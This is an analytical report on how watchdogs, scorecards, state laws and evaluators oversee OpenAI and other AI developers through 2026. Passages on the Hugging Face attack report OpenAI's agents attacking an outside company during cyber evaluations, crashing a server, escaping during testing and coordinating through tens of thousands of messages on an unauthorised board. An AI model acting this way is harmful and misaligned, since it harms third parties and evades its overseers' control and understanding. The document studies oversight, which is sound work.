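Not For Private Gain's November 2025 statement named five things to watch over the coming year:

1. whether directors who sit on both boards keep their two sets of duties apart;
2. whether the non-profit appoints a new, independent director who understands safety;
3. whether it finds a chief executive other than Sam Altman;
4. whether the Safety and Security Committee gets full-time staff and outside experts;
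5. whether OpenAI tells the public more, for example by releasing a 2024 document that defines the committee's powers.

The list was useful because the group wrote it before knowing the results. If the group had chosen its tests at the end of the year, it could have picked ones it knew the company had failed.

Not For Private Gain then published no further assessment for about ten months. EyesOnOpenAI was more active in public, and much of its new material came from *Musk v. Altman*, Elon Musk's suit over OpenAI's move away from charity, which went to trial in spring 2026. Directors testified under oath, and lawyers on both sides put internal messages and financial details into the public record, a process no charity could have paid for.

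On 6 May, during the trial, the coalition sent Attorney General Bonta a letter asking him to revisit the deal. Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026) summarises the coalition's concerns. The coalition thought the evidence showed leaders judging the company's structure by how much they would personally gain. It also pointed to messages between Altman and Microsoft executives Kevin Scott and Satya Nadella, which it said raised serious questions about whether Microsoft had hand-picked OpenAI's board. The coalition asked Bonta for an independent valuation of the non-profit's assets and a review of whether its board was independent enough.

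Court exhibits need careful handling because the lawyers who chose them wanted to win a case, and Musk owns a competing developer. A text message about possible directors shows that Microsoft expressed a view, but not that OpenAI's board followed it.

Financial interests are easier to document. *OpenAI Report Card*, which comes from the same writers as the May letter, lists several that came out in the case. About two months after the deal, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chip company Cerebras, in which Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo all own shares. *OpenAI Report Card* calls this part of a pattern of self-dealing. The shareholdings alone don't prove that, because a director can own shares in a supplier and still stay out of the decision to use it, but they are a good reason to ask who voted on the contract.

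In July, after OpenAI had filed its first paperwork for an initial public offering, EyesOnOpenAI turned to a different regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The SEC is the federal agency that oversees sales of shares to the public, and it can require sellers to disclose risks. Orson Aguilar and Catherine Bracy, who run coalition members LatinoProsperity and TechEquity, explained why the coalition had written to the SEC in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI’s corporate switch from nonprofit status* (Aguilar and Bracy, 2026). They argued that investors would be buying into a company that a charity controls, and that a court might one day order the company to give the charity more shares because no independent appraiser had checked the original division. They wanted the SEC to pause the sale or attach conditions until OpenAI had disclosed such risks.

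The SEC was a clever choice of audience because it can care about disclosure without caring about OpenAI's mission. It was also slightly odd for the coalition, whose members had spent more than a year asking for a stronger charity, to warn investors that the charity's control could cost them money. Both positions can be true, but if the SEC made OpenAI spell out that risk, investors might press the company to weaken the charity's powers.

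Aguilar and Bracy also reported that Bonta's office had confirmed an ongoing investigation into OpenAI in reply to a public-records request. Their article came out on 22 July, one day after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, and Bonta did not announce his formal investigation of the attack until September. The investigation confirmed in the reply was therefore probably about something else, but it is unclear what. California agencies may withhold investigation files, so such replies often come with a refusal to release records. Even so, the coalition learned that Bonta, to whom it had been writing, was still investigating the company.

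### A check, clause by clause

Not For Private Gain (2026) published its second assessment in early September, just before the deal's first anniversary. For each commitment, the writers cited the paragraph that contained it, searched the public record for evidence and gave it a rating. Where they couldn't find enough evidence, they named the document or fact that would settle the question.

The group rated 20 commitments and called none of them plainly broken. It rated five compliant. Another eight were "presumed compliant", which mostly meant that nobody had seen a breach and OpenAI had published little to confirm compliance. Three were potentially non-compliant, one was partially compliant and one was uncertain. The deadlines for the other two had not arrived.

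The table below follows five of the commitments to December 2026.

| Commitment | Due | Evidence | Rating in September 2026 | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a report on progress towards the mission | At least once a year, so the first by about late October 2026 | None published by September | To be determined | No report appears to be public |
| Appoint a second director who sits only on the non-profit's board | Late October 2026 | Paul Christiano joined on 9 September | To be determined | Met |
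| Give the non-profit the staff and resources it needs, including for safety oversight | Continuing | Secret services agreement; known hires work on grants and operations | Potentially non-compliant | No known staff for the committee, though Christiano has joined it |
| Let the Safety and Security Committee delay or halt models | Continuing | Its chair testified to two formal requests for delay | Compliant | Used at least twice; its role before the Hugging Face attack is unknown |
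| Consider only the mission in safety and security decisions | Continuing | The rule is in the company's charter; the attack raises doubts about practice | Potentially non-compliant | Unresolved; California is suing over the attack |

The annual report is the simplest item to check, because anyone can see whether it exists. Ebrahim (2026), a scholar of non-profits at Tufts University, writes that a public benefit corporation must report to the public every year, but Delaware law only requires a statement to shareholders every two years. OpenAI's duty to publish an annual report comes from the deal instead. OpenAI could argue that the first report should cover a complete year and so needn't appear on the anniversary itself, though that argument gets weaker each month.

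Ebrahim is right that the board decides what such a report covers, so a late report could also lack substance. *Not For Private Gain* tried to prevent this by listing in advance eight topics for the report to cover, including how the Safety and Security Committee learned of incidents and whether its powers would survive a public offering. Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026) shows that a developer can produce a report of this kind. It assesses progress in five areas and ends with comments from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose Anthropic's directors. But Anthropic wrote the assessment itself, so it sets a modest standard for OpenAI.

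**The second director** shows how fast a compliance check can go out of date. The September report noted that OpenAI had added only directors who served on both boards. *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) had reported their appointment in July. They are David Vélez, who runs Nubank, and Robin Vince, who runs BNY, and both banks are OpenAI customers. Soon after the report came out, OpenAI appointed Christiano, who had helped develop the main method of training chatbots on human ratings and later founded a non-profit that studies how to keep AI under control.

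Paul Christiano attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer, according to the Italian news report *Paul Christiano entra nel consiglio OpenAI* (2026). He is the kind of director Not For Private Gain had asked for in November 2025. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He also asked the world to judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results", which is close to what the coalitions say they are trying to do.

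*OpenAI Report Card* was more critical, saying that OpenAI had met the requirement but not its intent, since nine of the non-profit's 11 directors still sit on both boards. That criticism of the overlap is fair, but the paper was wrong to complain that OpenAI acted "at the last minute", because the appointment came about seven weeks before the deadline.

**Staff and resources** are harder to judge from outside. The non-profit had been almost inactive for years, and its reported spending fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019, according to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026). It made its first full-time hires only in March 2026. Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) lists leaders for life sciences, AI resilience and civil-society relations, a finance chief and a director of operations. None of those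 jobs is to help the Safety and Security Committee supervise the company. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in the Musk trial that the company "ensures safety" and that the non-profit is a "grantmaking organization".

Not For Private Gain took this as a sign that OpenAI's leaders see the non-profit as a funder and have forgotten its other job. The worry is reasonable, though a lack of announcements doesn't prove a lack of staff. The company could be lending employees to the committee under an unpublished services agreement. If it is, OpenAI could settle the question by publishing how many.

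The best news in the report was about the power to delay models. Zico Kolter, the computer scientist who chairs the committee, testified under oath in May that it had formally requested a delay twice. At other times, he said, its questions had delayed a model without a formal request, and the company had not resisted. But the public doesn't know which models he meant, how long the delays lasted or what worried the committee. Accepting a request is also an easier test for the company than obeying an order it would rather refuse. Without better evidence, "compliant" seems a fair rating.

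The Hugging Face attack was a harder test of the committee's oversight. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff linked suspicious activity by its agents to a cybersecurity evaluation, but advised that stopping the evaluation "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July. OpenAI patched it and resumed its cyber evaluations three days later, and the attack followed within a week. It is unclear whether anyone told the committee about these events before the attack. OpenAI has said the committee will oversee its investigation of the attack.

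This gap also affects the **duty to consider only the mission**. To show a breach, somebody would need to know who decided to carry on after 4 July and what reasons they gave. It would look like a breach if they wanted to finish the tests quickly because of a launch date, but if they honestly believed the patch had fixed the problem, they made a bad safety decision for permissible reasons. Not For Private Gain could establish the dates from OpenAI's own publications, but not the reasons.

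The two watchdogs also interpreted one piece of evidence differently. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's latest tax filing described its mission without the word "safely", which earlier filings had included. *OpenAI Report Card* counted this as removing safety from the mission. Not For Private Gain rated OpenAI as complying with its promise to keep the mission unchanged, because it found no change since the restructuring. The filing covers 2024 but only became public in November 2025, so it is weak evidence that OpenAI broke a promise made in October 2025, though it may still reflect the company's priorities.

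### Who kept the work going

Tyler Whitmer, Vivian Dong and Nathan Calvin signed both of Not For Private Gain's assessments. Hedley, the former OpenAI employee, signed only the first. Ben Rashkovich and Brian McGrail joined for the second, in 2026, and all five of its signatories worked for either Encode or Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. This looks like a small case of Weber's routinisation, in which a project that started with a former employee's knowledge of OpenAI became part of its signatories' jobs.

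EyesOnOpenAI has more members, but its size is harder to measure. The May release gives the coalition's size as "over 50" organisations in its first paragraph and "more than 60" in its last. The same few people spoke for the coalition each time, so an outsider can't tell how many members did any work after the deal or whether some had left. The number of active members may not matter much for this kind of oversight, since four or five people are enough to read a memorandum.

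The deal also gave critics further dates to plan around. Not For Private Gain had an anniversary to prepare for, and EyesOnOpenAI had the trial and then the public offering. OpenAI's finance chief told employees in August that it would be a public company in 2027 or sooner. If the offering involved reducing the non-profit's special voting rights, the non-profit would first have to give the attorneys general 21 days' notice. The coalitions would not receive that notice and might hear about it too late to comment.

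### How OpenAI and the officials describe the result

OpenAI presents the restructuring as a continuation of its mission. Its *Built to benefit everyone* says that the company "remains a nonprofit" and that the foundation controls the business. Its *Our structure* adds that the new form makes the mission and commercial success "advance together". Critics object mainly to this last claim because they expect the two to conflict. OpenAI can point out that the foundation now has far more money to spend and pledged in March to give away at least $1 billion within a year. Not For Private Gain welcomed the planned subjects of those grants but thought the pace slow for a charity with about $200 billion in assets.

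In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, OpenAI also announced a pilot in which four research organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, examine its models, safeguards and monitoring on site. These evaluators will probably learn things the coalitions never could, but their technical tests don't show whether a director considered the share price.

In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (California Department of Justice, 2025), Bonta said that a long investigation and extensive negotiations had won concessions to protect charitable assets, prioritise safety and keep OpenAI in California. He promised to keep "a close eye" on the company. His Delaware counterpart, Kathleen Jennings, said her office was willing to go to court.

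Bonta sued OpenAI a year later, but apparently not over the deal. His office had subpoenaed the company in September, and California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) described an inquiry into cybersecurity incidents and risks. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reported that in the November suit, Bonta calls OpenAI a public nuisance and its safety promises deceptive. He wants a judge to order changes and make the company give up profits from the practices he objects to. Neither that report nor the Los Angeles Times report mentions the restructuring agreements.

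He may have had good reasons to leave them out. A nuisance claim depends on what the agents did, which OpenAI has admitted, while a claim under the agreements could depend on what directors were thinking. The quarterly meetings may also have satisfied him on points that worry the coalitions. Neither office has published an assessment of OpenAI's compliance, so the public cannot tell whether the officials disagree with Not For Private Gain's ratings or have not made any of their own.

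### Whose pressure changed the plan?

EyesOnOpenAI says it helped push Bonta to investigate and helped get OpenAI to drop its original plan. Its role in prompting the investigation is doubtful, because Bonta said in October 2025 that his office had been investigating for a year and a half. That puts the start at about April 2024, a year before the petitions. By then Public Citizen had already written to Bonta and Musk had filed his first lawsuit.

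The petitions could still have affected the terms. OpenAI announced its change of course within weeks of them, after talks with both attorneys general and "feedback from civic leaders", in the words of Dev Newsletter's *State of OpenAI 2026* (2026). That phrase could refer to the coalition or to people OpenAI had chosen to consult, since the company set up its own commission of community leaders in April 2025 to advise on its philanthropy.

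Musk put a different kind of pressure on OpenAI in February 2025, when he and other investors offered $97.4 billion for the assets of its non-profit. The Financial Times reported that month that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the non-profit's board as a defence against a takeover. OpenAI's management therefore had its own reason to want the non-profit to have the power to appoint directors, although that power looks like a concession to critics. To its credit, Not For Private Gain mentions the report in a note to its first assessment, even though doing so weakens the case for its own influence.

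Most investors wanted the restructuring to go ahead. SoftBank had made part of its planned investment conditional on OpenAI finishing it by the end of 2025. This deadline probably strengthened the attorneys general, because officials who threaten to take another year over a decision can ask for more when each month of delay puts billions of dollars at risk.

Former staff are the hardest group to separate from the other critics. Twelve of them supported part of Musk's case in a court brief in April 2025, and others signed the open letters or, like Hedley, helped to write them. They could explain what the OpenAI Charter, a 2018 statement of principles, had meant inside the company. A lawyer in the Delaware attorney general's office later called the Charter one of the key concessions. The critics had asked about it in their August letter, so this is one of the better matches between a request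 and a result. But the Delaware office may well have reached the same view by reading the Charter.

Other requests failed. The August letter asked about the profit caps and control of AGI, but the deal preserved neither the old caps nor the non-profit's right to govern AGI. In 2025, EyesOnOpenAI didn't get the independent valuation it wanted, and it doesn't appear to have gotten one since its May 2026 letter. Overall, the terms are closer to what Not For Private Gain wanted than to what the larger coalition wanted. Perhaps the lawyers argued better, or their requests required OpenAI to give up less. The attorneys general's notes on the negotiations would help to settle this, but they are investigation files, which Bonta's office doesn't have to release.

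## What do repeated scorecards and legal reporting duties add?

OpenAI's restructuring agreements cover only OpenAI, so anyone who wants to follow the other frontier developers for years needs something else to check them against. Researchers can write a list of good practices and grade every company on it. Legislators can require companies to publish documents by fixed dates, and outsiders can compare those documents with what the companies do.

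### How a scorecard works

The researchers first choose indicators, which are questions narrow enough for two people to give the same answer. "Does the company publish a whistleblowing policy?" is narrow enough, while "Is the company careful?" is too vague. They collect evidence from company documents or a questionnaire and score each company on each indicator. Many then show the companies their draft scores so the companies can point out missed evidence. They publish the results and, if they still have the money and motivation, repeat the process a year later.

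Scorers can disagree even on narrow questions. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned eight promises companies had made from 2023 onwards into 30 yes-or-no indicators. Two researchers separately scored 16 companies and agreed on about 76% of the 480 decisions each had made. The whole team discussed the rest. Vague promises caused much of the difficulty. It is hard to say, for instance, what would count as breaking a commitment to "advancing privacy".

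On average, the companies had published enough to satisfy 53% of the indicators. OpenAI did best with 83% and Apple worst with 13%. The lowest average was for protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. Wang and colleagues give that average as both 17% and 22.9%, but only 17% fits their other results. Eleven companies scored zero and the other five got at most two of the three available points, so the average can't be above 21% (10 of 48 points).

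The highest average, 92%, was for labelling AI-made sound and images. It is also misleading, since half of the companies got full marks for not making models that produce either.

Wang and colleagues did this study once, with evidence up to the end of 2024, so it can't show whether a company has improved or slipped since. Two other scorecards, the Foundation Model Transparency Index and the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, have come out repeatedly.

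### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Researchers from Stanford and other universities started the Foundation Model Transparency Index in October 2023. It measures how much developers tell the public about their foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that other products are built on. Its 100 indicators, each worth one point, cover the data and computing power that went into the model, the model itself, and how people use it. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) reports the results of all three editions.

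| Edition | Companies scored | Indicators | Who gathered the evidence | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | Original 100 | The researchers | 37 |
| May 2024 | 14 | Same 100 | The companies, in reports to the researchers | 58 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 100 new or revised | Seven companies; the researchers for the other six | 40.69 |

The rise in 2024 is the best evidence that a repeated scorecard changes what companies do. When the researchers asked for reports, companies published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. This information accounted for about half of the points of three smaller developers. The companies wrote these reports for the index, so most of the disclosures probably wouldn't have appeared without it.

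But the companies changed what they disclosed, which doesn't necessarily make their models safer. Some of the new disclosures also took little effort. For example, several companies gained points by clarifying that they had not used human labour to create training data.

Wan and colleagues say that the progress made in 2024 has since reversed. The fall in the average doesn't show this by itself, because they had also rewritten the indicators, added companies such as xAI and DeepSeek, and gone back to searching for evidence themselves when a company sent no report. Mistral, a French developer, lost 37 points after it stopped sending a report, but Anthropic also stopped and lost only five. Meta lost 29 points and OpenAI lost 14, even though both sent reports. Those two had been the most open of the six companies that appear in all three editions, but ranked last among them in 2025.

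Repeated refusals to answer the same question are better evidence than the averages. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025, though its score was still among the three highest. That comparison doesn't depend on the other 97 or so indicators.

The team had good reasons to change the list of indicators. For example, developers had begun to train models on text written by other models, which the old indicators weren't designed for. The team could keep the series unbroken by scoring companies on both lists in the year of the change, much as statisticians do when they replace the goods in a price index. That would take more work, though, and the 2025 edition already took the team a year.

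Five of the largest developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, placed in the middle of the 2025 ranking. IBM, which sells mainly to other businesses, scored 95. Wan and colleagues suggest that the five want to avoid a very low place but see little benefit in a high one. If that explanation is right, fear of embarrassment can lead a very secretive company to disclose a little more, but the index won't lead OpenAI to disclose as much as IBM.

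### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter, grades AI companies on safety. The fourth edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, covered nine companies with 37 indicators in six areas. The institute's staff collected the evidence and sent the companies a survey. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades for the areas they knew about, and the institute averaged them. The table shows the overall grades in the last two editions and the latest grades for "existential safety", meaning plans to prevent an AI catastrophe.

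| Company | Overall, December 2025 | Overall, July 2026 | Existential safety, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | D |
| Meta | D | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | D | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | F |
| xAI | D | F | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | F |

These two editions are easier to compare than those of the transparency index, since 35 of the 37 indicators were in both. Still, each expert decides how much weight to give each indicator, and one expert was new in 2026. OpenAI's drop from C+ to C could easily reflect a change in how the experts graded. Grades changed more over a longer period. A forum post, *Future of Life Institute AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*, quotes an IEEE Spectrum article on the first edition, in which Anthropic got a C, Meta failed, and OpenAI was among the companies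 with a D+ or lower.

The overall grade also hides differences between areas. All six count equally, so Anthropic's B+ for sharing information offsets its D+ for preventing catastrophe. This makes the overall grade a poor guide for readers who care mostly about catastrophe.

Some companies have reason to question how neutral the index is. The graders don't work for the developers, but several belong to the movement that criticises AI companies. Sneha Revanur founded Encode, David Krueger runs Evitable, and Stuart Russell testified for the defence when a Stop AI member was on trial. One indicator is whether a company has endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence, which the institute itself organised, and on another, companies earn credit for answering the institute's survey. None of this makes the grades wrong, but it makes them easier to dismiss. Mistral, which came last and didn't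 answer the survey, said the framework didn't suit its approach to developing models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*.

Companies can also stop cooperating. In *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, Cumming (2025) announced for the institute that five companies had taken part in the December survey and called this a win for transparency. Five also took part in 2026, but xAI was no longer among them.

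### Does repetition change conduct?

The July index reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, the four companies with the best grades, had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models came close to a danger limit. They did so while the institute was grading them, and its graders cared about these pledges. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) suggested that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had built anything durable to replace it.

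That is discouraging, but it doesn't prove that the grades had no effect, because the companies might have dropped more promises without them. Researchers can't easily compare graded companies with similar ungraded ones, since both indexes grade all the main frontier developers. A more practical test would be whether a company improves faster on practices that earn points than on similar practices that don't. Nobody seems to have done this, and faster improvement on the graded practices might only mean that the company was trying to raise its grade.

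Both indexes also depend on what companies choose to reveal. The Future of Life Institute admits that it can't verify companies' claims and has to assume that their official reports are truthful. Its index of 7 July 2026 ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly because of the company's wide range of tests. On the same day, OpenAI resumed the cybersecurity tests from which its agents later attacked Hugging Face. The graders, whose evidence stopped on 3 June, had no way to know that the agents had been leaving one another messages on an unauthorised board since May.

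A scorecard that tests the models themselves avoids this problem. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), published on 1 December, introduced an index of how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. The tests include attempts to trick models into answering the harmful requests. A company can't improve its result by writing a better policy document. But such a test covers only the model's answers, so it wouldn't have shown that OpenAI's test environment had a flaw, or who decided to carry on after the first warnings.

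Scorecards may be more useful to campaigners than to the companies' managers. Ranking Digital Rights has used an older index since 2015 to score technology and telecoms companies on users' rights. Wang and colleagues describe a 2024 study of this index by Kogen, who read the organisation's internal documents and interviewed people from 11 companies and 14 civil-society groups. Kogen found that the index had given social movements information that was easy to understand, adaptable to their own campaigns and likely to interest journalists.

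Repeated scorecards also preserve other people's work. The safety institute's index still uses the list of research papers that AI Lab Watch compiled before its founder stopped updating it, with newer papers added. The index takes its indicators for company safety frameworks from SaferAI, another non-profit. If one of these groups closed, a good part of its method would survive in another group's scorecard.

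### A coalition made mostly of investors

Investors use similar information when they question a company's managers. The World Benchmarking Alliance, a non-profit that ranks large companies on their social and environmental records, has run a coalition on ethical AI since 2022. According to the Alliance's *Plugging the AI transparency gap* (2025), investors looking for guidance drove the coalition's growth from 44 members to 78. It now has 64 investors and 14 civil-society groups.

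Having so many investors probably helps the coalition last. Pension funds and fund managers employ staff to talk to the companies they invest in, and those staff will still be employed when AI is out of the news. A fund that tracks the whole stock market can't easily sell its Google shares, so it has a reason to keep asking questions. After three years of approaching companies, the coalition has also begun to publish how individual companies respond to investors.

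On the other hand, the coalition would shrink to 14 members if investors lost interest and left. Climate Action 100+, a large investor coalition on climate change, lost the fund management arms of JPMorgan and State Street in February 2024, after Republican politicians had attacked such groups. The AI coalition's investors manage a combined $11.3 trillion, but that figure counts everything they manage for their clients, most of which has nothing to do with AI, so it doesn't guarantee that the coalition will last.

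Investors also affect what a coalition can ask for. This coalition wants companies to adopt better policies, make someone responsible for them and disclose more, which are sensible requests that also help investors judge risk. A coalition with 64 investors is unlikely to ask Google to stop training its next model. Some investors would have a selfish reason to ask, since a fund invested across the whole economy would lose a great deal in a catastrophe. But a fund with a large stake in one developer may mainly want that developer to beat its competitors.

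Shareholders can pressure only companies whose shares they hold. OpenAI won't have public shareholders until it completes its planned offering, so a pension fund that wants to question it has to go through Microsoft or another investor.

### What the new laws make companies publish

Reporting laws add deadlines and penalties to scrutiny that otherwise depends on surveys companies can ignore. California's SB 53 applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and it places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. According to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), these large developers must follow their published safety frameworks and review them at least once a year. Before releasing a new model, they must also publish a report on what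 it can do and how they assessed its risks.

| Law | Start date | What outsiders can read | What goes to officials |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Safety frameworks; a report on each new model | Incident reports within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk; summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months |
| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Safety frameworks | Incident reports within 72 hours |
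| Illinois, SB 315 | Probably 1 January 2027 | Depends on the final rules | Depends on the final rules |
| European Union, AI Act | 2 August 2025 for general-purpose models; fines possible from 2 August 2026 | Summaries of training data | Technical documents; for the most capable models, risk assessments and incident reports |

The Illinois date is an inference from the state's usual rule that a bill passed by the end of May takes effect on the following 1 January, unless the bill sets another date. In July, the Future of Life Institute listed SB 315 among the state laws in force or about to take effect.

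The public documents matter most to watchdogs because they record a company's promises with a date. Someone at The Midas Project can save a framework in January and compare it with the report on a model released in June, without needing a source inside the company or a reply to a survey. If a watchdog closes, the next one can use the same documents.

The documents that would have been most useful before the Hugging Face attack go to officials rather than the public. From 2027, California's emergency office must publish a yearly summary of incident reports without company names, which may show that incidents are increasing but not which companies had them. Under EU rules, developers likewise send their fullest risk assessments to the EU's AI Office.

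Officials can be short of information too. The Associated Press reported that California complained of OpenAI's "lack of transparency" in its November lawsuit. SB 53 had then been in force for more than ten months.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex allegation

The first public dispute over SB 53 came five weeks after the law took effect. On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex. *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report for the release, called it the company's most capable coding model so far. It was also the first model to count as a "high" cybersecurity risk under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's own set of safety rules.

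The framework listed extra safeguards for models at that level, meant to catch a model that deceives its developers, sabotages safety research or hides what it can do. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported The Midas Project's accusation that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards. Following the framework was voluntary until January. If the accusation was right, OpenAI broke the law by not following it.

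OpenAI answered that The Midas Project had misread the framework. It said the safeguards were necessary only if a model also had "long-range autonomy", the ability to work alone for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex hadn't shown this. The company conceded that the wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified it in the safety report. It also admitted that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes and its own experts' judgement.

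The Midas Project replied that an earlier and weaker OpenAI model had already topped public tests of how long a model can work alone, so the company couldn't be sure about this one. It also said OpenAI should have fixed any unclear wording before the release. Nathan Calvin of Encode also read the documents and didn't find them ambiguous. Tyler Johnston of The Midas Project called the episode embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little. A company can choose its own safety plan and change it, as long as it follows the plan and tells the truth about it.

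I find the watchdog's second point stronger than its first. Doing well on a public test doesn't prove that a model has the kind of autonomy OpenAI had in mind. But a rule hardly restrains a company that can decide what the rule meant in the same document that announces the release.

Ten months later, there has been no public ruling. California's Department of Justice told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the law but wouldn't confirm or deny an investigation. Reports of the state's November lawsuit don't mention SB 53. That may be because the Hugging Face attack is easier to explain to a judge than a dispute over the words "in conjunction with", or because the law's fines are small for a company of OpenAI's size.

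In May OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework to comply with SB 53 and the EU's code of practice. Not For Private Gain, in its September compliance report, called it a weaker version of OpenAI's old framework. The old framework commits OpenAI to working with outside testers, while the new one says only that OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input". The new framework also mostly covers models that OpenAI releases, whereas the old one covers models it uses internally.

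The Midas Project soon accused OpenAI of breaking the new framework as well, over the missing risk tiers. Capital.ro's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI*, which relays a Fortune report, names three releases between June and September, including GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had assessed these models under the older Preparedness Framework, which it said was still the basis of its approach. It said the new framework explained how its practices matched the legal requirements. The Midas Project objects that the older framework has no separate category for loss of human control.

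It isn't known whether the February accusation influenced the May framework, but the order of events points to a weakness in this kind of law. If a company can be fined for breaking its own plan, its lawyers have a reason to make the plan shorter, and careful reading by a watchdog gives them another. The state could reduce the problem by setting minimum contents for a framework. OpenAI has asked for something in that direction. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that the company wanted SB 53 to require monitoring of models during training and testing, the stage at which its own agents had escaped.

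The federal government could also override state laws. According to the California Department of Justice, Attorney General Bonta has opposed all three federal attempts to stop states from regulating AI. A fourth attempt might succeed, and the companies could then stop publishing some of the documents that watchdogs rely on.

### Europe's Advisory Forum

The EU AI Act gives civil society a formal role, which the American laws don't. It provides for an Advisory Forum of companies, academics and civil-society groups to advise the European Commission and the AI Board, which represents national governments. The Forum must meet at least twice a year and publish an annual report, so in principle it should be a good example of continuing oversight.

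The Commission closed applications in September 2025. Seven months later, it hadn't announced any members, and 30 organisations signed a protest letter coordinated by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law. Statewatch reprinted it as *Joint letter to challenge the delay and limited transparency*. The signatories, who included Amnesty International and the European consumers' organisation BEUC, said that officials had told them too little about the timetable. Important decisions on how to apply the law were already under way or finished.

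The letter also says that such a delay hurts groups that represent people harmed by AI. Without a forum, being heard depends on already knowing the right officials and being able to afford to be in Brussels, and these groups often have neither the contacts nor the money. They also need meeting dates in advance so they can raise money and keep staff free for the work. It is unclear whether the Forum has met since the letter.

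Even if it ran on time, the Forum wouldn't replace independent groups. The Commission appoints the Forum's members, some of whom come from industry, and the Forum can only give advice. It has no right to see a developer's internal test results. Member organisations hoping for reappointment might also hesitate to criticise the Commission in public. The Forum would be most useful to groups that keep publishing their own findings and bring them to its meetings.

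### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work within the company, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. These evaluators are meant to see models before release, along with the company's safeguards and records. OpenAI's November pilot with four research organisations is an early version of this arrangement.

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, showed the value of such access when it investigated the agents' behaviour after the Hugging Face attack. It reported that about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, which nobody could have counted from OpenAI's website. An evaluator on site at OpenAI in May might have asked about the message board before the attack, though OpenAI's own staff noticed the agents' messages at the time and didn't understand them.

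The main weakness is that the company issues the invitation, so it can pick evaluators it likes and decline to invite back a troublesome one. An evaluator that needs access next year has a reason to soften this year's report, even if nobody asks it to. The Future of Life Institute now asks companies whether each of their outside testers has financial or governance ties to them, or depends on them for business. It would also be useful to ask this about embedded evaluators, and whether they can publish without the company's permission.

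Technical evaluators also leave questions about a company's governance to the watchdogs. Watchdogs could monitor the evaluators' arrangements too, by asking each company once a year who its evaluators are, how long their contracts last and which of their reports have been published in full.

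## How do funding and company pressure affect scrutiny?

Sending five companies the same questions every year costs little, but the person who does it needs a salary. In most groups that salary depends on a few donors, many of whom made their money in technology. The companies are far richer than their critics and have spent money on lawyers, elections and grants in ways that can make criticism harder.

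### Who pays

Over the past decade, rich technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars persuading elite institutions to take the risk of extinction from AI seriously, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*. The money paid for research and for training people who now work in universities, think tanks, government and AI companies.

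Protest groups have operated on much less money than some other AI safety organizations. PauseAI's global body operated on under $600,000 in total from 2023 to mid-2026. Kairos, which recruits and trains people for careers in AI safety, announced in September 2026 that it had raised $50 million, according to a post listed in EA Forum's *Building the field of AI safety*, which is more than 80 times PauseAI's total.

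The Future of Life Institute is said to be PauseAI's largest single funder, though this is hard to confirm from public figures. The institute has the money for this because in 2021 Vitalik Buterin, who co-created the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gave it coins that it valued at about $665 million. It has also funded 30 projects by people who make videos and posts about AI safety, and it planned to spend $100,000 a month on them.

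Pull the Plug's organisers say their backer works in the AI industry and wants to stay anonymous. Formosa Deportiva reports that technology insiders fund several of the campaigns against faster AI development. Insiders have reason to hide their names, since an employer might sack them. But anonymity stops outsiders from checking whether the donor works for a rival of the company the group is protesting against.

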